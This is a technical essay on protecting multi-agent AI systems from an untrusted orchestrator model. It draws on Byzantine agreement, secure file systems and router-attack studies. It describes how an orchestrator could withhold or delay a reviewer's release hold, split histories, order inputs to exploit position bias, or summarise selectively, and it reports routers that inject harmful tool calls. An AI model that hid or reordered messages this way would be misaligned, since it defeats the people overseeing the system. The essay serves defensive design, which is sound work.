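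Signatures are still useful here, but they can't control who sees which authentic notes. Suppose the reviewer writes in note 4 that a cancelling customer gets back every instalment, then corrects this in note 5 to say that a handling fee is deducted. The orchestrator delivers note 4 to both workers but note 5 only to the tester. The coder then builds a full refund while the tester checks for one with the fee deducted, though all their notes have valid signatures. The coder's notes run from 1 to 4 without a gap, so the numbering doesn't reveal that a fifth exists. If the orchestrator keeps delivering notes selectively, the two workers end up with conflicting histories.

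*On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2025) distinguishes authenticated links, which let the recipient verify who handed over a message, from authenticated messages, which let the recipient verify who wrote it. On a hub, authenticated links don't help the recipient identify the writer, because the orchestrator hands over every message. For a similar reason, Lamport and colleagues recommend that unsigned messages between processors travel over fixed lines. If the messages go through a switching network instead, the designers have to count its switches among the generals, because the switches may be faulty too.

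### What one direct channel restores

If the developer adds a direct channel between the coder and the tester, these two workers and the orchestrator form the triangle that the signed method requires. If the orchestrator then gives the workers conflicting signed assignments, each worker sees both. If it gives an assignment to only one worker, that worker passes it on to the other. The tester can also send the coder the reviewer's note 5.

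The channel doesn't have to carry much data, because the workers can exchange hashes of their assignments and notes and send the full text only when the hashes differ.

This doesn't help the release program, which still depends on the orchestrator for everything it receives. The guarantee holds only between parties that have an honest path between them. If a developer can provide only one direct channel, the best place for it is probably between the reviewer and the release program, since a lost "hold" there does the most damage. If the channel also identifies who is at the other end, the reviewer doesn't need to sign the "hold" for the release program to trust it. A signature would still be useful later as evidence of why the release stopped.

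A direct channel also makes silence informative. Lamport and colleagues show how a recipient can conclude that nobody sent a message. Let μ be the longest time that it takes to produce and deliver a message, and τ the largest difference between the two parties' clocks. A message that the sender should begin at time T on its own clock will arrive by

T + μ + τ

on the recipient's clock. If the reviewer has to begin its verdict by noon, messages take at most 30 seconds and the clocks differ by at most two seconds, then by 12:00:32 the release program knows that the reviewer sent nothing. A message that goes through an untrusted orchestrator has no such μ, because the orchestrator can hold it for as long as it likes.

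A direct channel doesn't have to be open all the time. Bonomi and colleagues study networks whose links come and go. A message in such a network can wait at a relay until the next link opens, so they ask how many relays an attacker would have to control to cut off every route between two parties during a given period. If the two parties have a direct link at any moment in that period, no number of relays is enough. A reviewer that can reach the release program for one minute in every hour can therefore stop a release, if the release program waits for that minute.

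The developer needs at least four direct channels to give all five trusted parties in the payment system an honest path to each other. The layout of these channels affects speed. With m traitors, an order may need up to m + d steps to arrive, where d is the greatest distance between two loyal parties. With one traitor, four channels in a chain give d = 4, or five steps. Four channels from the reviewer give d = 2, or three steps, but they make the reviewer a second hub, so the design fails if the reviewer fails. A sound harness that carries messages verbatim between all the components has the same effect as a full set of direct channels.

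Even with every channel in place, the components can agree on a wrong order. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system with a faulty radar that may produce wrong readings. An agreement method can at most ensure that all the processors use the same readings. Similarly, if the orchestrator gives the coder and the tester the same wrong refund rule, they will agree on it.

### Counting separate paths

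If a direct channel isn't practical, a developer can send a message through several relays. Two paths are separate if they share no relays. Let t be the largest number of relays that may be dishonest.

With signatures, t + 1 separate paths are enough. The dishonest relays can block at most t of them, so at least one copy arrives unchanged, and the recipient can recognise it by its signature.

Without signatures, the recipient has to count copies, which takes 2t + 1 paths. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) describes how. The sender and the recipient know in advance which paths the copies should take. Each relay adds to the message the name of the neighbour that handed it over, rather than its own. A dishonest relay can't keep itself out of the record, because the next honest component adds its name. The recipient discards any copy whose recorded route doesn't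 match the plan, and accepts a version if t + 1 of the remaining copies agree on it. Dishonest relays can spoil at most t copies, so t + 1 matching copies can't all be false. This leaves at least t + 1 true copies, so the recipient can always accept the true message.

With only 2t paths, the vote can tie. If half the copies read "hold" and half read "approve", the recipient can't tell which half passed through the dishonest relays. Dolev considers two honest parties connected only through relays u and w, one of which is faulty. The faulty relay can act as a "filter", so that the two parties always receive different versions, and knowing that either u or w is faulty doesn't help them.

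Randomness doesn't rescue the recipient either. Desmedt and Wang (2018), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited*, cite a proof by Franklin and Wright that with 2t paths no method can push the chance of error below

½ × (1 − 1/q),

where q is the number of possible messages. For a choice between "hold" and "approve", q is 2 and the chance of error is at least one in four.

A path back from the recipient can replace one of the forward paths. With one dishonest relay, Desmedt and Wang need only two paths forward and one back. The method also keeps the message secret from a relay that only listens, and it works as follows, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime:

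1. The sender splits the message M into a random number s₀ and the remainder s₁ = M − s₀, and sends one part along each forward path. Neither part reveals anything about M on its own.
2. Along with each part s, the sender sends a tag a × s + b. The numbers a and b, which the recipient needs to check the tag, travel along the other path. A relay that changes its part doesn't know them, so it has almost no chance of producing a matching tag.
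3. If both tags are correct, the recipient adds the two parts together.
4. If a tag is wrong, the dishonest relay must be on one of the forward paths. The return path is therefore honest, and the recipient uses it to send back everything it received, together with a new key.
5. The sender sees which path altered something and sends the message again along the other one, with a tag made from the new key.

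There are still three paths in total, as in Dolev's count, but only two of them have to run forwards.

The requirement rises to 3t + 1 paths if all the paths run one way and the method must keep the message completely secret and never fail. This result comes from *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (Dolev, Dwork and colleagues, 1993), whose methods don't depend on any code being hard to break.

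| Dishonest relays | Paths with signatures | Paths without signatures | Paths without signatures, all one-way, if the message must stay secret and never fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| t | t + 1 | 2t + 1 | 3t + 1 |

When one orchestrator is suspect, signatures reduce the number of separate paths required from three to two. Two connections that pass through the same company's API router are not separate, because they share a relay. Two orchestrators that run on the same model are hardly separate either, since whatever makes one dishonest probably affects the other. The same problem arises when copies of a model vote on an answer.

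### What relay services did in 2026

API routers are the best place to look for evidence about dishonest relays, because they should deliver every message unchanged and researchers can test whether they do. They also matter in practice because a coding assistant acts on the tool calls it receives, so a router that alters one controls what the assistant does on the developer's computer.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers touched cloud credentials planted as bait by the researchers, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet after the wallet's key passed through it. Signatures would stop the injected code but not the thefts, which only require the router to read the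 traffic.

Nine in 428 is about 2%, but we can't infer the share of all traffic at risk from this, because nobody knows how much of it goes through routers like these. A request may also pass through more than one router. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, customers typically choose only the first router in a chain and can't see the rest. If each router in a chain of three independently had a 2% chance of being malicious, about 6% of requests would pass through at least one malicious router.

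A router can also become malicious without its operator's knowledge. In March 2026, attackers released versions of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router, that collected users' credentials. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions this case as background to its own experiment, which measured what happens after a router alters a tool call.

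They ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real programming tasks through a router they controlled. The router inserted one harmful tool call per run, drawn from a set of 400. The four agents blocked none of them. Modes with tighter permissions or built-in automatic review did no better. The review requests went through the same router, so it also stood between the agent and its reviewer. The missing-path theorem describes this situation.

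The user would have had little reason to suspect anything. In a further test with Claude Code and four models, the agent's task completion rate fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues then tried separate reviewing models with direct connections to their providers, using a procedure modelled on Claude Code's own. These reviewers blocked between 39% and 64% of the harmful calls, depending on the model and the type of alteration. Between 9% and 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless. This partial success is about what one would expect, because a direct connection protects the reviewer's verdict on its way back, but the reviewer still can't see the original tool call and has to judge from the content alone whether something is wrong.

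If the provider signed each tool call, the agent could check the signature. Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the model and the customer, and Fu and colleagues conclude that providers need to offer a guarantee of this kind.

In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found less sabotage but many other discrepancies. They tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, half of them below the official prices, and found no confirmed cases of injected code in 3,332 responses. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because most of these services had to offer public prices and take card or PayPal payments, and the tests used single, harmless requests that contained no secrets and ran no real tools. Wu and colleagues warn against combining the two rates.

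Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten differed in accuracy from the official service on at least one of the two models. The gap between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later and again found differences at six of these nine. A difference in accuracy doesn't prove that a relay substituted a cheaper model, because the relay might have added its own instructions or changed the settings.

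Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, which the official services never did. All four had stopped by the second round. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens and two of the relays counted 4,416. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of these five relays, and it had charged the customer for the extra tokens.

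A provider's signature on the answer wouldn't be enough to verify such a bill. Wu and colleagues point out that even a signed token count may not have been measured correctly. The customer also can't tell from a signature which instructions the relay added to the request, unless the signed record includes the request as the provider received it.

### Hardware that proves which program is running

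Xie and colleagues looked for a remedy that doesn't require the providers to do anything. Their router, AEGIS, handles messages inside an enclave, a protected region of a processor that even the computer's own operating system can't read or change. A customer on the other side of the world can't see what is running in there, so the hardware has to prove it. This is called attestation, and it works in four steps:

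1. When the enclave starts, the hardware platform computes a hash of the exact program that it has loaded.
2. The platform signs a statement that contains this hash, the enclave's key for encrypted connections and a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. Only if both are right does it send the request, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

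The enclave passes the request to a provider and returns the answer unchanged. The list of providers it may contact is part of the program, so the operator can't redirect the traffic. Software outside the enclave chooses an account and tracks usage, but never receives the text. Xie and colleagues tested the types of attack Liu and colleagues had described. All of them worked against an ordinary router and none against AEGIS. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds per request.

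In terms of the Byzantine generals problem, attestation places a loyal relay on a machine that may belong to a traitor. The machine's owner still controls its power supply and network connection, and can make any request fail. Attested hardware therefore provides integrity and confidentiality (except that the owner can still see the length and timing of messages), but not completeness or liveness, so a second path is still necessary.

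The hash is only as informative as people's knowledge of the program behind it, because "attestation proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues write. They kept the part of AEGIS that handles messages to 851 lines, and anyone can rebuild the program from its published source and check that the hash matches. In a small trial, they planted ten faults in the code and asked two ordinary coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten.

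A developer could use an attested relay of this kind to carry the reviewer's notes verbatim, which would do the harness's job on an untrusted machine. The developer could also run the orchestrating model itself in an enclave. Users would then know that this particular model wrote the output and that nobody edited it before it left the enclave, which would rule out the kind of substitution that a cheap relay might make.

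Attestation would not show that the model is honest. People can read 851 lines of code and work out what they do, but nobody can do that with the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where a model issues a harmful tool call on its own. If an attested orchestrator drops the reviewer's warning, the attestation remains valid because the expected program did run.

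## Deciding order and timing

A relay that can't alter a message can still choose when to deliver it. Suppose the reviewer approves version 12 of the payment software at 10:00, finds the refund bug at 14:00 and signs a "hold". The release program follows the orchestrator's instructions and puts version 12 on the live servers at 14:30. The hold arrives at 15:00. The approval and the hold have valid signatures and consecutive numbers, and everything in them is true, but the shop has been paying out wrong refunds for half an hour.

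If the reviewer writes the time inside the signed note, anyone investigating later can see that the hold took an hour to arrive. But this doesn't help the release program, which had received only a genuine approval by 14:30.

*Building Trustworthy Storage Services out of Untrusted Infrastructure* (Li, 2006) distinguishes attacks on integrity from attacks on freshness. A file server attacks integrity by returning a modified file, and freshness by returning an authentic but outdated one. Users who remember the last version they stored will notice if the server returns an older one, but they can still miss a change that somebody else made.

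A missing change can make the remaining ones dangerous. MIT's lecture notes *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* describe three programmers who share a file server. The first adds password protection to a login program, the second adds remote access to a network program, and the third packages everything for release. If the server hides the first change from the third programmer, the package offers remote access without password protection, even though the programmers wrote every line of it.

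### What silence means

The release program cannot distinguish a hold message that is slow to arrive from one that the untrusted model has withheld. Setting a deadline does little to help unless the developer knows how long an honest delivery can take.

Designers of replicated databases face the same problem. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) starts from the well-known result that, if messages can take arbitrarily long and components can fail, no agreement protocol can guarantee both that it always reaches a decision and that it never decides wrongly. Designers therefore allow late messages to stall the system but not to cause a wrong decision.

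This is another reason for the release program to wait for an approval and treat silence as "do not act". In the example it had an approval, but an old one, so the approval must also be recent. The reviewer could put an expiry time in each approval. If approvals expire after ten minutes, the orchestrator can exploit a withdrawn one for at most ten minutes, provided the reviewer's and release program's clocks agree.

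The release program can avoid relying on the reviewer's clock by asking a fresh question:

1. It picks a random number and asks the reviewer, through the orchestrator, whether the code with a given hash may go live.
2. The reviewer signs its answer together with the hash and the number.
3. The release program acts only if a signed approval containing that number arrives within 60 seconds of the question.

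The reviewer can't have signed the answer before the question existed, so the approval is less than 60 seconds old. The orchestrator can still delay or discard either message, but then the release doesn't happen. However, the reviewer has to be available whenever a release is due, which is easier for a model than for a person.

"Do not act" is a safe default only if inaction is harmless. If the reviewer finds a bug in live software and the orchestrator withholds the warning, doing nothing leaves the bug in place. The developer can limit the harm by having the shop's software switch off instalments unless a new approval arrives every hour. The shop then loses some sales if an approval is lost, but it makes wrong refunds for at most about an hour if a warning is lost.

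### How SUNDR exposes conflicting histories

A fresh approval protects a single decision, but the members of a project also need to work from the same record of what has happened. On a hub, the orchestrator usually keeps that record. Li, Krohn and colleagues solved much of this problem for shared files in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* in 2004. They were concerned about sites such as SourceForge, which hosted the code of more than 20,000 software packages. In 2003 an attacker had taken control of the main servers of Debian, a version of Linux, and the administrators froze development for several days to check for damage by hand.

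SUNDR is a file system that assumes an attacker may control the server completely. In a simplified version, the server stores an ordered list of everything that users have done, including reading files. Before a user reads or changes anything, the user's software goes through four steps:

1. It asks the server for a lock, so that only one user acts at a time, and downloads the list.
2. It checks each user's latest signature, and checks that its own user's previous operation is in the list.
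3. It replays the operations to work out what the files now contain, and checks that each change came from somebody with permission to make it.
4. It adds the new operation, signs it together with the whole list before it, sends the result to the server and releases the lock.

A hash chain condenses the list into one short value. Let oᵢ be the operation at position i, H the hash function and ‖ the joining of two strings. Then

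hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(oᵢ)),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each value depends on all the earlier operations and their order, so two users with the same hᵢ have the same history up to position i.

Suppose that the orchestrator keeps a log of this kind for the payment system, and that each new entry contains the chain value of everything before it. The orchestrator could try to hide a hold as follows:

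1. The reviewer adds o₁, "approve version 12".
2. The release program adds o₂, "preparing to release version 12". Both parties now have the value h₂.
3. The reviewer finds the refund bug and adds o₃, "hold version 12". The reviewer's value is now h₃.
4. The release program asks for the log. The orchestrator leaves out o₃ and sends only the first two entries.
5. The release program finds no hold, so it adds its own third entry, o₃′, "releasing version 12", and puts the code live. Its value is h₃′, which differs from h₃.
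6. The reviewer adds o₄, "refund bug still open", which contains h₃. The orchestrator can't show this entry to the release program, which would expect h₃′. It can't show o₃′ to the reviewer either, because that entry contains h₂ and the reviewer would expect h₃.
7. The release program sends the reviewer one direct message, "my value at position 3 is h₃′". The reviewer compares it with h₃ and discovers the split.

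The guarantee here is fork consistency, which means that two parties shown different histories can never again see each other's updates without exposing the intermediary. Li's definition requires that each user's history fit into a single valid order of events, that all users see their own past operations, and that any two histories containing the same operation by an honest user be identical up to that operation. The third requirement prevents the orchestrator from rejoining the two histories after step 5.

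The log therefore prevents the orchestrator from delivering the hold at 15:00 as if nothing had happened, as it did in the example at the start of this section. This works only if the log includes reads. According to MIT, a server could otherwise hide an update when a user reads a file and reveal it unnoticed when that user next writes. The orchestrator could instead refuse the reviewer a turn to write, but then the reviewer would know that the hold was not in the log.

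The full version of SUNDR avoids sending the whole history each time by having each user sign a snapshot of the files, together with a count of each user's operations so far. Snapshot x can come before snapshot y only if no count in x is larger than the matching count in y. In the example, the counts for the reviewer and the release program are (1, 1) after the second entry. The reviewer's hold makes them (2, 1), but the server conceals the hold from the release program, whose next operation makes them (1, 2). Neither snapshot can come before the other, so any user who sees both knows that the server has split the history. SUNDR was about as fast as NFS, a standard network file system that lacks these checks.

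SUNDR can't detect every omission. Suppose one user logs in, changes a file and logs out, and a second user later reads the file without knowing whether the first was there. If the server discards the change, the second user can't tell. Li and colleagues show that this is the only remaining undetectable attack on the files, and that no system can do better without a trusted party that stays online. This exception is awkward for the payment system because the hold may be the last thing the reviewer writes before going offline.

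One remedy is a "time stamp box", a small trusted computer that updates one file on the server every five seconds. If two users both see the latest update, the server can't have split them for more than five seconds. The box needs no direct channel to either user, so it would also work on a hub. If the orchestrator splits the release program from the reviewer, only one of them can keep receiving the box's updates. The release program should hold the release if its updates stop. If the reviewer's updates stop instead, the reviewer learns within seconds that something is wrong, but the release may still go ahead.

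Direct contact is more useful. SUNDR's users could publish their network addresses in shared files and then keep telling each other about their latest operations. Li and colleagues add that users who fear an attacker may cut these connections can stop using the files during an outage. This is the "do not act" default again. The release program should likewise compare hashes with the reviewer before it acts. In the example, the direct message came only after the faulty code was live.

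### How SPORC recovers from a split

*SPORC* (Feldman, Zeller and colleagues, 2010) applied similar ideas to documents that several people edit at once. Its untrusted server only numbers, stores and sends out the edits, which are encrypted so that the server can't read them. The server's basic program is about 300 lines long.

The users could do without a server, but then they would have to wait for one another. The researchers give the example of someone booking a meeting room, who wants to know quickly that the booking is final, without waiting to hear from a colleague whose laptop is switched off. A central server can settle the order immediately, even if the users don't trust it with anything else.

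Each edit contains the number of the last edit its author had received and the chain value up to that point. The author's signature covers both. A recipient computes the chain value from its own copy of the history, and a mismatch shows that the server has given the two users different histories.

The users' own software merges simultaneous edits using operational transformation. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the text ABCDE. Alice deletes the fourth letter and gets ABCE, while Bob deletes the second and gets ACDE. If they then applied each other's instructions unchanged, Alice would get ACE and Bob would get ACD. Bob's software therefore changes Alice's "delete the fourth letter" to "delete the third letter", because his deletion moved the later letters up by one, and both users get ACE.

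Splits are like simultaneous edits on a larger scale, so users can repair them in much the same way:

1. Two users discover by email or another direct route that their chain values differ.
2. They abandon the server and agree on a new one.
3. They go back to the last point at which their histories matched, and one of them uploads the history up to that point.
4. Each user resubmits the edits made after the split, and the software merges them. If an edit appears in both histories, the software adds a further edit that cancels the duplicate.

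Feldman and colleagues describe this procedure but did not build it into their prototype. A malicious server can erase its copies of the edits, so the procedure can't repair every split unless users keep copies of all the edits they have seen.

Recovery works well for text because people can undo edits. In the payment system, the same procedure would produce a single log containing both "hold version 12" and "releasing version 12", but the shop wouldn't get back the refunds it had already paid. Some conflicts also need a person's judgement. For program code, the researchers suggest that the software insert a conflict marker and leave the decision to somebody who can understand both changes.

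SPORC uses a slightly weaker guarantee called fork* consistency, under which users may need to exchange two messages instead of one to expose a split. Li explains that this avoids the two rounds of communication that full fork consistency takes for each operation, one to learn the current history and one to add to it. With a single round, a server that has already split two users can get both to accept one operation from a third user, but not that user's second. If users compare histories at regular intervals and find no conflict, they can be sure only that there was no split before the previous comparison. To be sure about a release at noon, they have to wait for two successful comparisons after noon.

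Neither system can prevent a split or force a server to deliver anything. Both also let the server choose the order of two entries that arrive at about the same time. If the reviewer submits a hold just as the release program submits "releasing version 12", the orchestrator can put the release first, and an honest orchestrator might have done the same.

SPORC's barrier entries would help with this. Every later entry must take account of a barrier, and the users' software checks that the server enforces this rule. The release program could send the fresh question described earlier through the log by posting its intention to release as a barrier, then releasing only after the reviewer has added an approval that refers to it. The order of the two original entries would then no longer matter, because the reviewer would decide after learning that a release is imminent.

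These protections would add very little delay to an orchestrated system. In tests with sixteen people editing a text document over a local network, SPORC took about 33 milliseconds to deliver an edit, including about 10 milliseconds to compute the signature. A language model usually takes much longer than 33 milliseconds to write a sentence.

### What a compromised delivery server can still do

The Messaging Layer Security architecture, published in 2025 as RFC 9750, shows how far engineers have taken this approach for group chats. Most chat messages can arrive in any order, but every member must apply changes to the group in the same order. If one member removes Carol while another adds Dave, members who apply the two changes in different orders will end up with different encryption keys.

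Beurdouche and colleagues describe two ways to decide the order of changes to a group. In the more common one, members trust the server to decide which change came first. In the other, members who receive a change wait briefly in case a competing one arrives, then all apply the same fixed rule to choose between them. The second method removes the server's power to break ties and may keep the service more available, but members may temporarily have different views of the group, which they must then reconcile themselves.

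A developer could use a fixed rule in the payment system too. The simplest rule is that a hold always overrides an approval of the same version, whichever arrives first. The orchestrator then gains nothing from reordering the two, and the reviewer has to approve a new version after the repair.

A fully compromised server still can't read or forge messages, but it can block changes to the group, including the removal of an intruder. It can also give out old encryption keys for people who are about to join, so the recommended defence is to make keys expire. There is no technical fix for a server that refuses to deliver messages, so Beurdouche and colleagues leave that problem to customer service.

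For a chat group, that means complaining to the provider or switching to another. For the payment system, it means replacing the orchestrator, which requires somebody to notice the problem and have the authority to act.

### Replacing a leader that stops or slows down

Some databases replace an unresponsive coordinator automatically. The best-known method, usually called PBFT, keeps copies of the data on 3f + 1 servers and tolerates f Byzantine ones. One server acts as leader and decides the order of requests. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2011), in *Prime*, describe the procedure:

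1. A client sends a request to the leader.
2. The leader proposes a position for it in the sequence and tells the other servers.
3. The servers tell each other which proposal they received. A server that has the proposal and 2f matching messages announces that it is ready to commit.
4. A server that collects 2f + 1 of these announcements carries out the request when its turn comes.

If the leader does nothing, the client eventually stops waiting and sends its request to all the servers. They forward it to the leader and start a timer. If the timer runs out, they vote for a replacement. Installing the next leader takes 2f + 1 votes, where f is the number of faulty servers, so with one faulty server it takes three votes out of four.

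The clients and servers need links that bypass the leader, so the method can't work on a pure hub, where the missing-path theorem applies. It could work for the payment system if the developer provided standby orchestrators and the harness delivered the reviewer's notes to all of them.

A slow leader is harder to deal with than a silent one because it keeps making some progress. PBFT servers set a timer only for the oldest request in their queue, so in the worst case a leader can keep its position while handling only one request per timeout. Timing every request to prevent this would make the servers suspect an honest leader during a sudden burst of requests. Amir and colleagues attribute the problem to the other servers not knowing how fast an honest leader could work under the same conditions.

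Steward's developers discovered the problem in 2005, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) arranged a simulated attack on the system. Steward passed the tests as the researchers had defined them, because it never gave a wrong answer and never stopped. But in one experiment it slowed to 20% of its potential speed, and the developers later worked out that an attacker could reduce it to about 1%. PBFT has a similar weakness. The *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures* slides by Clement, Marchetti and colleagues give PBFT's speed as 62,000 requests per second at best and 1,000 with a faulty leader.

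Aardvark, the system that Clement and colleagues built in response, lets a leader keep its position only while it works fast enough. A new leader has to propose something at least every 40 milliseconds, or the other servers will move to replace it. After five seconds it must also reach 90% of the best speed achieved under recent leaders, and this requirement rises steadily until even a good leader fails to meet it and the next one takes over. To stay as long as possible, a faulty leader has to provide about 95% of an honest leader's speed. The protection reduces peak speed by more than a third, from 61,710 requests per second for PBFT to 38,667 for Aardvark on the same machines.

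Aardvark also checks for favouritism. The other servers note when a client's request reaches them, and they replace the leader if it then handles two requests from another client first. An orchestrator that delayed only the reviewer's messages would fail a check like this.

High average speed doesn't guarantee that a particular message gets through promptly. Amir and colleagues make this objection to protocols that rotate their leaders, and it matters for the payment system, where one late hold can do more damage than a thousand late progress reports. Their system, Prime, is designed to provide a stricter guarantee called bounded delay. Once the network is stable, bounded delay limits the time between an honest server receiving a request and all the honest servers in the stable part of the network carrying it out.

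Prime achieves this mainly by limiting the leader's job. The leader's work depends on the number of servers but not on the number of requests, so heavy traffic does not justify a delay. The other servers measure the delays between themselves and use them to judge how quickly the leader should respond. In tests by Amir and colleagues, Prime was about ten times as fast under attack as existing protocols.

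Slow leaders were still a practical problem in 2026. *Ambulance* (Giridharan, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists default timeouts of two seconds for the blockchain Sei, five for Microsoft's CCF, seven for the database Neo4j and 30 for the blockchain Diem. Operators choose long timeouts because honest servers are sometimes slow too. There are reports of several systems pausing for more than seven seconds for ordinary reasons, such as a program freeing memory. A system with a short timeout replaces healthy leaders, and each replacement uses substantial resources, but a long timeout leaves everybody waiting for a failed leader.

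In their system, the other servers compete with the leader instead of waiting for a timeout. While the leader works on its proposal, they prepare their own by a method that takes more steps, so a healthy leader finishes first. If it doesn't, the others have already done part of the work needed to continue without it. When the leader slowed down by one or two seconds, the longest delays were 1.6 to 3 times shorter than with a leading timeout-based system.

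These methods depend on requests being small and similar, which an orchestrator's tasks are not. An orchestrator may take ten seconds or an hour to plan a change to payment software, so its speed on one task is a poor guide to how long the next should take. Prime's approach suits an orchestrator better. A developer can separate the orchestrator's fixed duties from its open-ended ones and time only the fixed ones. Forwarding a signed note is the same small job every time, so the developer could require the orchestrator to do it within five seconds and have the release program return a signed receipt. If no receipt arrives, the reviewer knows something has gone wrong, but it still needs another channel to respond.

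### The order in which a reviewer reads

Order can matter even when everything arrives together and on time. A language model comparing two answers sometimes prefers one because of its position (position bias). A model reading a long file may also give some parts too little weight because of where they appear. If the orchestrator arranges the material for a reviewer, it may therefore influence the verdict without changing or omitting any of the text.

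Testing a reviewer with documents in random order can overstate how well it performs when an untrusted model chooses the order. Five documents can be arranged in 120 ways. Suppose the reviewer notices the refund bug in 114 of these arrangements and misses it in the other six. It would catch the bug 95% of the time if the order were random, but an orchestrator that knew the six arrangements could make it miss the bug every time.

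Numbered notes let the reviewer restore the order of messages from one sender, but they don't determine whether the coder's note should come before the tester's. The harness can settle this by sorting the material by a rule fixed in advance, or by shuffling it with random numbers that the orchestrator can't predict or influence. For an important decision, the harness can also present the same material twice, the second time in reverse order, and refer the case to a person if the verdicts differ. The developer can use the share of past cases in which the verdict changed to estimate how sensitive that reviewer is to order, which is more relevant than a figure for another model on another task.

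## Summarising what others said

Suppose the reviewer writes a full page about version 12 of the payment software. The reviewer praises the code's structure, suggests clearer names for two functions and, near the end, writes "do not release until the refund bug is fixed". The orchestrator has 40 pages like this from different components, and the user wants a one-paragraph summary.

The reviewer's signature can't protect the orchestrator's summary, because a signature covers only the exact text that was signed. The orchestrator can sign the summary, but this shows only who wrote it. The reviewer could read and sign it too, but would then have to read every report that mentions its work, and could vouch only for the part about its own page.

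### Support and completeness

A reader who doubts a summary can check whether the source supports each statement and whether anything important is missing. The reviewer's page supports the summary "The reviewer had a comment about refunds", but the summary leaves out the only part that should stop the release.

A reader can check whether the source supports a summary by comparing each sentence with the passage it is based on. The reader needs only those passages.

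Completeness is harder to check because missing information leaves no text in the summary to inspect, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out. The checker has to start from the source. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which studies summaries of hospital stays, judges whether each sentence of the patient's record is important enough to belong in the summary and whether the summary covers it. A sentence that belongs but isn't covered is an omission. A person checking one of these summaries this way would have to read about 580 sentences, which is the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

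The checker also needs a standard for which facts are important, and experts don't agree on one. Lin and colleagues showed two board-certified clinicians 250 possible omissions from 25 summaries, along with the full records. At least one clinician judged 141 of them to be clinically meaningful, but both judged only 71 to be. The standard is clearer when the summary is used to make a particular decision. For the payment software, a fact is important if knowing it would change whether the user wants the release to go ahead.

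Even checking for a single known fact is difficult to automate. Karkehabadi and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They pick a fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well".
2. They replace it with a plausible alternative, such as "nearly two thirds".
3. They measure how probable a language model finds the same summary given each version of the source.

If S is the summary, X the original source, X′ the altered one and ℓ the average log-probability of the summary's words, the score is

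Δ = ℓ(S given X) − ℓ(S given X′).

Δ should be large if the summary mentions the fact, because the summary then fits the altered source worse, and near zero if it omits the fact. Given one summary with the fact and one without, the method ranked them correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best method that used only the text. Part of the signal came from wording rather than meaning, and correcting for this lowered the figure to between 59% and 62%. The method is also limited because somebody has to choose the fact to test, and a user who already knows about the refund bug doesn't need the summary to mention it.

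### How far a known reporting rule can move a reviewer

Selective reporting can sway even a reader who knows about it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the outcome honestly, and the judge knows how the prosecutor chose to investigate.

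We can apply their numbers to the payment team. Suppose 30% of proposed changes are safe, the reviewer approves a change only if it is at least 50% sure that the change is safe, and the orchestrator's goal is to get as many approvals as possible. The reviewer sees only a report of "ready" or "not ready". The orchestrator reports "ready" for every safe change and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones, and the reviewer knows this.

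Out of 1,000 changes, 300 are safe and 700 are unsafe. All 300 safe changes and 300 of the unsafe ones are reported as "ready". A "ready" change therefore has a 50% chance of being safe, which meets the reviewer's bar, so the reviewer approves all 600. Without reports, the reviewer would have approved none, because a 30% chance is below that bar. With complete information, it would have approved only the 300 safe changes.

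The reports don't help the reviewer. If it rejected every change, it would be right about the 700 unsafe ones. With the reports, it is also right about 700 changes, because it approves 300 safe ones and rejects 400 unsafe ones.

A short argument shows that no rule can do better for the orchestrator. Let p be the share of changes that are safe, t the reviewer's threshold and q the share that it approves. Since the reviewer approves only when it is at least t sure, at least a share t of the approved changes must be safe. Safe approved changes therefore make up at least q × t of all changes, and they can't make up more than p. So

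q × t ≤ p, which gives q ≤ p/t.

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the limit is 60%. At a threshold of 90%, it is one third.

| Reviewer's threshold | Most changes approved, out of 1,000 | Unsafe changes among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 600 | 300 |
| 75% | 400 | 100 |
| 90% | 333 | 33 |
| 99% | 303 | 3 |

Making the reviewer stricter blocks none of the 300 safe changes in any row, because in this model an orchestrator whose goal is to get approvals responds by reporting more accurately.

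The bound assumes that the share of safe changes is below the threshold, since otherwise the reviewer would approve everything by default. It also assumes that the orchestrator cannot influence that share and that the reviewer knows it. If the reviewer believes that 30% of changes are safe but the true figure is 20%, it approves 54% of changes under the same rule, and only 37% of those are safe.

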